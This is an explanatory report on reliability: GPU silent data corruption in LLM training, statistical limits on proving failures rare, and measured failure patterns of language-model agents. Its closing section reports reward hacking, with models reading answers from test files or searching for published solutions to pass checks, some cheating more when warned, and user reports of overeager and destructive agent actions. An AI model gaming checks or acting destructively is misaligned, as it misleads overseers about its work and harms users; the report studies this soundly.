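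Testing processors during normal operation can reveal faulty ones sooner. In 2022 Meta reported that tests lasting a fraction of a second, run alongside real work, found 70% of the known corruption cases within 15 days. Longer tests during maintenance took about six months to find the same share. Meta kept both because 23% of the faulty processors failed only the maintenance tests and 7% failed only the short ones.

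Companies disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and do not think ordinary ageing explains the early failures. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, blame gradual wear, based on a study of 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) at ByteDance. A quarter of the faults appeared before deployment and 40% about a year after it. That timing would also fit a small manufacturing defect that gets worse with use, and 23 GPUs from one company are too few to settle the matter. Both explanations imply that chips need further tests after they enter service.

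### Hardware faults in model training

Training a large language model can use thousands of GPUs for weeks. The GPUs repeatedly combine their results to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so one wrong value can affect the whole model. If the damage remains in the finished weights, every copy of the model has it, and a fault in one chip can thus become a systematic fault in a product.

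Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance for *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) and found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job using 10,000 GPUs. Only three caused a visible training failure. All 18 could be reproduced on the same GPUs, though not on every attempt. One was a single flipped bit in memory that the error-correcting code should have caught but did not.

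Some of the monitoring used checksums to check calculations. Suppose a GPU multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The GPU can get the same totals with less computation by first adding up each row of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty circuit produces 23 instead of 22, the first row of the product adds up to 42, which doesn't match the separately calculated 41.

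For large matrices, the check takes a tiny fraction of the work of the multiplication. Training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding produces small mismatches even on a GPU with no fault. Lei and colleagues calculated the totals at higher precision and repeated any suspicious calculation to confirm the error. They also compared results that the training software already calculated twice for other reasons. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that the system did not cover.

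In a separate trial on eight faulty machines, the system identified all eight and the vendor's diagnostic tests identified two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor, since these machines were in service only because they had passed earlier stress tests. But Zheng and colleagues also report that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. They recommend replaying the exact training job that had the problem, with the same data.

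### What fault-injection studies add

Real faults are too rare and unpredictable for many experiments, so researchers also corrupt calculations deliberately to study the effect on training. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during matrix multiplication while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the faults raised the final loss, a measure of prediction error, from 3.50 to 3.61. The researchers then added a detector that recomputed the latest step whenever it detected a sudden jump in the size of the weight updates. This brought the loss back to 3.50 and added about 1% to the running time.

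This is encouraging for brief disturbances, but the researchers switched off the faults during the recomputation, whereas a defective GPU might repeat its error. Zheng and colleagues replayed the jobs that had exposed their defective GPUs and found that some gave a wrong result every time, while others did so only once in 100 million attempts. Recomputing on the same GPU would usually fix the rare errors but never those that occur every time.

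The detector also misses some harmful faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted only ten values at a time while training a model with the Llama 3.2-1B design. Without protection, the final loss rose by 0.0172. Detectors for loss spikes or invalid numbers left this increase unchanged, and Altenbernd and colleagues' method reduced it only to 0.0108. The most lasting damage in the forward calculation came from faults in the attention step, which sets how strongly each word is influenced by the others. These faults were hard to notice because they barely changed the loss at first. Recomputing that step every time and adding two other safeguards removed almost all the damage, and increased running time by 1.65% on this model and 6.76% on another. These tests also assumed that a fault would be gone on the second attempt.

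In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) instead simulated permanent defects in 7,664 training runs of two small models. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with prediction quality within 1% of normal. Some of the others got steadily worse without producing an invalid number. In another group, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted away from those of a healthy run, and these models scored lower on language tests. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware worked correctly.

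All these experiments depend on how closely the artificial errors resemble real ones. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, with one signal at a time stuck at 0 or 1. About half of the 600 million wrong values were zero, and only 1% were infinite or otherwise invalid. Fewer than 40% of the remaining errors involved a single bit. The errors tended to appear at regular intervals in memory. Independent single-bit flips therefore poorly imitate the errors of a defective GPU, and a detector that looks for invalid numbers would miss most of these errors.

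The simulation is limited because real defects can also delay a signal or cause failures only at certain temperatures. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* by training models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Altenbernd and colleagues report that checksums on matrix multiplication, which had helped at ByteDance, mostly failed to detect the errors on those machines, probably because the faults were in other circuits.

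A correction scheme is only as reliable as its fault model, the set of assumptions about which errors occur and how they are related. Data from real machines can show that these assumptions are wrong, as happened with processors that had passed their factory tests. When a training step looks suspicious, repeating it on a different GPU is safer than using the same one, because the second attempt can succeed whether a stray particle or a defective chip caused the problem.

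## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in *N* demands, engineers need about 3*N* tests without a failure. A target of one failure in 1,000 requires about 3,000 such tests, and "five nines" (99.999% success) requires about 300,000. Computers can often run that many tests quickly, but making the tests resemble real use and detecting every failure are harder.

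### The rule of three

A component that fails on any one demand with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long clean run would be very unlikely if *p* were large, so a clean run is evidence against large values. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%.

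Tests that include some failures can still support a limit. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the same reasoning. If a component fails *k* of its *n* tests, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. For one failure, the equation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 4.74/*n*.

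| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 1,700,000 |

The 95%, which is easy to misread, describes how often the test catches a component that fails once in 1,000 requests. Suppose a company tests 100 different agents on 3,000 requests each, and every agent fails once in 1,000 requests on average. About five will pass all their tests by luck, even though all five still have that failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe the 95% as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. But Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the chance of a claim being true is a different kind of confidence, which requires a stated belief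 about the failure rate before testing begins.

### What the tests have to be like

The calculation assumes that the test inputs follow the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the software receives in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The combination never appears in the old operating records but occasionally occurs in a new installation, and each time the software stops doing its job. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

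A mismatch between the tests and real use matters more when the target failure rate is lower. If one real request in 10,000 is of a kind that the tests never include, the component might fail on all such requests, which would add 1 in 10,000 to its failure rate. That would hardly affect a claim of one failure in 100, so requiring the tests to be "identical" to real use seems too strict for modest targets. But it would make a claim of one failure in 100,000 false, no matter how many tests the component had passed.

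The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a company reaches 300,000 runs by replaying 1,000 requests 300 times each. The repeats help find random faults but reveal little about systematic ones. If every run succeeds, the company has shown only that fewer than about three requests in 1,000 trigger a fault that recurs every time. Hidden memory can also link runs that look separate. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up, to help generate random numbers, so each run inherits something from the one before. When tests may be correlated, failures in a row require even more testing, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

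The component must not change during testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as evidence for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. If a tester finds a failure and repairs the fault, the result is a new program, and the old program's failure-free runs no longer count in the formula.

Finally, the person or program checking the results has to recognise every failure. If the checker notices only half of them, a test record with no observed failures limits only the rate of noticeable failures, so the limit on the total failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. The tests provide no information about any kind of failure that the checker never notices.

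### Butler and Finelli's calculation

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to software whose failure could kill people. They used an aviation-style target of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, 114,155 years with ten copies running side by side, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing would have to run even longer than this, because a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to last three times as long to support the claim with 95% confidence.

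Engineers had hoped to shorten testing with reliability-growth models. Testers repair each fault as they find it, and the model extrapolates from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates rest on the favorable assumption that the trend holds far beyond the data.

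Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them helps less. In a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires running the repaired program for a long time.

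### Can agents use the exception?

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few demands and can be tested much faster than they operate. The target applies to a whole mission, so a system that handles fewer demands per mission can tolerate a higher failure rate on each. If every test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls as follows:

| Demands in real use | Expected test time for 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission |
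|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not expect this to help much. A flight-control computer needs at least about ten inputs per second, and slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

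An agent that handles refunds partly fits the exception. It may receive only 1,000 requests a day, and the company can run hundreds of copies at once against a duplicate of its order database, so calendar time is not the main obstacle. Money and judgement are. Suppose that each run costs 10 cents and that a person needs two minutes to decide whether the agent handled the request correctly:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs (95% confidence) | Cost of runs | Time to judge them |
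|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million | 100 million hours |

The first target is easy to reach, but the second is practical only if software does most of the judging. A program can compare the final state of the database with the correct one, but someone has to know the correct state in advance. That is easiest for invented requests, which may not resemble what customers write.

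A second language model could act as the judge. If it wrongly flagged one good run in 1,000, people would have 300 runs to review out of 300,000, about ten hours' work. Missed failures are more serious because they make the agent look better than it is. The company could plant known failures among the runs to measure how many the judge misses, but this would give little information about kinds of failure nobody thought to plant.

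The same shift has happened in conventional software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheaper computers had made very extensive testing on emulators feasible. They argued that confidence is then limited by how far the test set-up and the checker can be trusted.

### How much can earlier evidence add?

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how it was designed, how similar systems have performed and what other checks have found. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with test results. Littlewood and Strigini used it in their 1993 paper to work out how strong the prior belief would have to be to conclude that failures are rare.

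They began with an observer who has no useful prior knowledge and who sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. In one example, an engineer who wants to conclude from the same test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours would have to start out believing that the chance was already about 46%, so the test would have raised it by only about four percentage points.

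Few kinds of evidence can justify such a strong belief. If a development method has met its target in all five earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives the next project a one in seven chance of falling short, which is far too high for a life-critical system. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not by the several orders of magnitude required. One alternative is to design the wider system so that it does not need such reliable software.

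Almost 20 years later they thought the basic message still held. They complained that the industry had not collected basic facts about its own methods, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also denied having set a numerical limit, although other writers often credited them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They called it absurd to apply one limit to every system, since what can be shown depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. This seems right, and it makes Rushby's figure of about 10⁻⁴ more useful as a guide to the usual effort than as a limit. A company whose test runs take little effort and whose checker is trustworthy can go further.

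Bayesian methods normally require a probability for every possible failure rate. Experts can seldom provide that, so analysts fill in the gaps with a convenient curve, which may be too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by asking the expert for only one or two beliefs and finding the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with them.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99% confident that a component's failure rate is below 0.0005 per demand, and who will say nothing more. Before any testing, the worst case is a 99% chance that the rate is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the component always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

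0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

Now suppose that the component passes 50 tests. It clearly does not fail every time, so the remaining doubt has to take a different form. The worst case is a rate low enough to have a fair chance of surviving 50 tests but high enough to cause trouble later, which works out at about 0.02. A component with that rate would pass all 50 tests with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, compared with 97.5% for one with a rate of 0.0005. By Bayes' theorem, the 1% doubt shrinks to 0.376%, and the probability of failure on the next demand becomes

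0.99624 × 0.0005 + 0.00376 × 0.02 ≈ 0.000573

By the rule of three, 50 clean tests alone would only support an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate. The result therefore rests almost entirely on the expert's 99% confidence, and it isn't justified if that confidence is misplaced. The method prevents analysts from adding optimism, but it can't remove optimism already in the expert's judgment.

The calculated probability also never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the component passes, because the expert has not said how likely lower failure rates are. Bishop and colleagues show that it can fall further if the expert believes there is some chance that the component has no faults. That belief might be reasonable for a short program that engineers have formally verified, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

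The software protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware system. The regulators accepted the software on the weaker claim, which extensive statistical testing later supported with high confidence.

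Zhao and colleagues extended the method to self-driving cars, which fail during testing and which manufacturers keep changing. Their version can account for observed failures and lets an assessor state how the failure rates before and after a change are likely to be related. They suggest that prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. For a refund agent, an action gate could provide similar evidence, but only about the failures it can block.

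*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs could lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors tried to use them conservatively, if they recorded that a safety monitor had failed but not whether it had missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Successful interventions are also hard to confirm. If the monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Agents present the same problem, because a log showing that an action gate blocked a refund does not show whether the refund was wrong.

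### Estimating rare failures of language models with fewer runs

The rule of three treats every test alike. If failures cluster on certain inputs, testers can learn more by concentrating on those. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), using three fairly small models and school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. The failures clustered strongly: on a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Another model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

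The method first draws problems evenly and records which values appear in the failures. It then makes those values more common in the next batch, and repeats this for ten rounds. The final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each failure. If the search has made a problem 20 times as common, a failure on it counts as one-twentieth of a failure.

In the best case, with one model on one type of problem, the method needed 156 times fewer test problems than even sampling to reach an equally precise estimate. It gave no reduction for the same model on another type of problem, where the model failed more often and less predictably, and no other pairing of model and problem type gave a reduction of more than about 17 times. These figures count problems rather than model calls. The models answered each problem several times and the majority answer counted, so each problem in the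 best case required 16 answers. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without this voting, and most agents run without it.

The resulting interval covers the failure rate of the majority answer on one family of problems, drawn evenly. It would not hold for a different mix of problems, and it could be too narrow if the search overlooked a rare cluster of failures. The researchers could check their intervals against a known rate, which they had calculated from a billion resampled runs, and they reported only settings that passed the check. A company testing a new agent would not have that reference. Nor does the method help if it finds no failures to learn from. In those cases Kim and colleagues fell back on the exact limit, which after a million clean problems was 5.3 in a million. (The figure is 5.3 rather than 3 because they used a two-sided interval with 99% confidence.)

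Other researchers have concentrated on the operational profile, which is how often users need each kind of work. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model called HIP-LLM. It divides a language model's work into domains and subdomains, such as coding and coding in Python, estimates the failure rate in each, and weights the results by the operational profile. Results in one subdomain also inform the estimates for related ones. The analyst supplies a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, and HIP-LLM produces a range of estimates that reflects both the limited data and the uncertain beliefs.

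The share of each type of request can matter as much as its failure rate. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of simple refunds and 2% of disputed ones. If 5% of requests are disputes, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. If the share of disputes rises to 20%, the rate is 0.48%, although the agent has not changed. A company unsure of its future mix of requests can repeat the calculation for several mixes and plan for the worst plausible one.

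HIP-LLM estimates both the failure rate and the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. It assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose successive tasks affect one another through memory or tools need a different model. HIP-LLM might apply to a refund agent if each case started in a fresh session and the whole case counted as one task, but not if a mistake in one case altered records that the agent used in the next.

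A third approach forecasts failures that have not yet appeared. A model that responds safely to a request once may still have a small chance of responding badly the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chance for each request in a sample, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to a much larger number of requests.

In an invented example, the worst request in 100 might produce the bad behaviour with probability e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, and the worst in 1,000 with probability e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of e⁻⁴, about 2%, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of e⁻², about 14%. A test of 1,000 requests could easily produce no failures, but the rise in these probabilities would still be a warning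 of trouble at a larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, that share fell to 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method therefore gives a useful early warning but not an upper limit with a stated confidence. It assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. It could also miss a fault with a sudden trigger, such as a counter that overflows, because the sample would contain no sign of it.

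A model update undermines all of these results. The new version may fail on different inputs, so the search for clusters, the failure rates in each domain and the extrapolated curve all have to be redone. Earlier results can serve as prior evidence, but only to the extent that the company has grounds to believe the new version is no worse on the requests that matter. Waiting for experience in service is a poor alternative, because the model may be replaced before enough accumulates. An agent with 1,000 requests a day would take 300 days to complete 300,000. If the supplier replaced the model every 90 days, each version would complete at most 90,000 requests, and even with no failures that would support a limit of only about one failure in 30,000.

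## How often do language-model agents fail, and in what way?

Recently measured failure rates for language-model agents range from under 1% to more than half of all runs, depending on the model, the task and what counts as a failure. An average rate doesn't show whether failures occur at random or recur on the same kinds of request, which a company needs to know before it can decide what to do about them.

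### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a company runs two refund agents many times on the same 100 test cases, and each agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The first has a 10% chance of failing on each run, whatever the case. The second always handles the same 90 cases correctly and always gets the remaining ten wrong, perhaps because they involve orders that arrived in several parcels.

Two measures distinguish these agents. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds on a given task with probability *p*, then

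pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Testers calculate each figure task by task and then average over the tasks.

| | Fails at random | Always fails the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 (at least one success in eight runs) | 99.999999% | 90% |
| pass^8 (eight successes in eight runs) | 43% | 90% |

Each case's success rate has to be raised to the eighth power before averaging across cases. Raising the overall 90% to the eighth power gives 43% for both agents, which is wrong for the one that always fails the same cases. Most real agents probably fall between these two. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 80 cases and succeeds half the time on the other 20 also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is about 80%.

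The pass@k figure suits work in which someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the others, such as searching for a proof that a computer can check. For refunds, pass^k is the better guide because every run affects a real customer, and eight customers with the same complaint all expect the right answer.

An agent that always fails the same cases is easier to manage if the company can identify those cases and send them to a person. But its failure rate is more sensitive to changes in the operational profile. If a warehouse problem raises the share of split deliveries from 10% to 50% of requests, the failure rate of an agent that always fails on split deliveries rises to 50%, while the agent that fails at random still fails 10%.

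Pan and colleagues recommend reporting whether all *k* runs succeed, because average accuracy measures capability rather than reliability. They would also count an agent as successful when it finds that it lacks the information to decide and passes the case to a person. That seems sensible, but the company then has to track how often the agent escalates, since an agent that escalated every case would never fail.

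### What repeated runs show

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

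Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed that setting. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A separate language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity.

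Their measure of outcome consistency starts from the share of runs, *p̂*, in which the agent succeeds on a task. The score for that task is

(2*p̂* − 1)²

and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score only 0.04. Over many runs, the refund agent that fails at random would score 0.64 and the one that always fails the same cases would score 1. So would an agent that failed at everything, which is why the score means little without the success rate beside it. Five runs also flatter an erratic agent somewhat. One that succeeded or failed on the toss of a coin would score 0.2 on average, because five tosses rarely split evenly.

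Outcome consistency was low for every model, and even the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

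Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well. Rewording the instruction caused more trouble, although the effect differed greatly between models. A company that tests its refund agent with only one wording per case may therefore miss failures that appear when customers phrase the same request in hundreds of ways.

Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Calibration alone does not help a company choose which cases to check. An agent that succeeds on 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not show which cases are wrong. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher on the tasks that the agent gets right. It generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models.

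Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each with only one version of the software around the model. The language model that judged violations can be wrong, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Running the models at temperature zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in use. With only 26 customer-service tasks, one task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points.

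The study also predates the models that companies can now buy, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. A large enough gain in accuracy would solve much of the problem by itself, since an agent that succeeded 99.9% of the time on every task would score above 0.99 for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument only for agents with nearly perfect accuracy. Below that level, two agents can be equally accurate but have very different patterns of failure.

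### How reliability falls as tasks get longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, is shorter.

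*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

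The 12-hour figure is already out of date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon on METR's original test had been doubling every four months, which would turn 12 hours into 48 in eight months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extends the test to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When they were asked to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

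A 50% horizon is a poor guide to the tasks an agent can do reliably. Suppose that every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. A model with a 12-hour horizon then completes a task of *t* hours with probability 0.5 raised to the power *t*/12:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

These figures come from assuming constant risk and are not METR's measurements. The horizon averages over many tasks, so a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks could mean either that the model has an even chance on each task or that it always completes half of them.

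Longer tasks reduce reliability much more in some kinds of work than in others. A study published in March 2026 tested ten models on 396 tasks in four bands of length, with 23,392 runs in all. Between the shortest and longest tasks, a score for how well performance held up fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The models that did best on short tasks were often not the most reliable on long ones. The most capable models had the highest rates of "meltdown", up to 19%, because they tried ambitious plans that sometimes got out of control. Adding software to remember earlier work worsened all ten models' performance on long tasks.

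### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

The 37% success rate calculated earlier, for a hundred steps with a 1% chance of error each, assumes that an agent can't recover from an error and that its error rate stays constant. Neither assumption always holds for real agents.

An agent can sometimes correct its own errors. If a database rejects a badly written query, the agent can read the error message and try again. If an agent makes an error on one step in a hundred but corrects nine out of ten of those errors, one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent completes a hundred-step task about 90% of the time.

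The error rate can also rise during a task, as the model's input grows longer and fills with its own earlier output. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.1% at the first step to 2% at the hundredth, the success rate for the whole task would be about 35%. A company that tested only the first few steps would predict 90%.

One error can also cause others. Suppose an agent opens the wrong customer's account in 1% of cases and performs all its remaining steps on that account, but otherwise makes no mistakes. On average, 1% of its steps are wrong. Multiplying the success rates of the steps would again predict a success rate of 37%, but the agent completes 99% of its cases correctly. Each failure is much worse than a single wrong step, however, because the agent may change the address, cancel an order and issue a refund for the wrong person.

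Figures from daily use allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's own researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
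| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the risk per hour were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The October figure would fall from 46% to 21%, and the March figure from 23% to 5%. Both actual declines were much smaller.

Recovery from errors may be part of the reason, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one kind of task and 20% of another, for an average of 50%. If both kinds of task become twice as long, the rates fall to 64% and 4%. The average is then 34%, rather than the 25% it would be if every task had started at 50%. OpenAI's tasks do vary in this way. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

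OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to greater ability. They also choose which long tasks to delegate, and may pick those that suit an agent. A failure in these figures means the agent did not finish without help, which usually takes up some of a researcher's time. The refund agent's worst failures, by contrast, are those that nobody corrects.

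### When a failure looks like success

User complaints give some idea of how agents fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the incidents. The model labelled 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated 121 incidents as severe. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs the users made. Only 6% of the reports were labelled "reward hacking", but users can report only what they notice, and reward hacking is easy to miss.

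*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking, often called cheating, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, if a company scores its refund agent by the number of cases marked "resolved", the agent could cheat by marking cases resolved without looking at the orders.

Cheating can greatly inflate a measured success rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by, for example, searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. Explicit instructions not to cheat, with warnings about the consequences, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated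 more when given a prompt against cheating.

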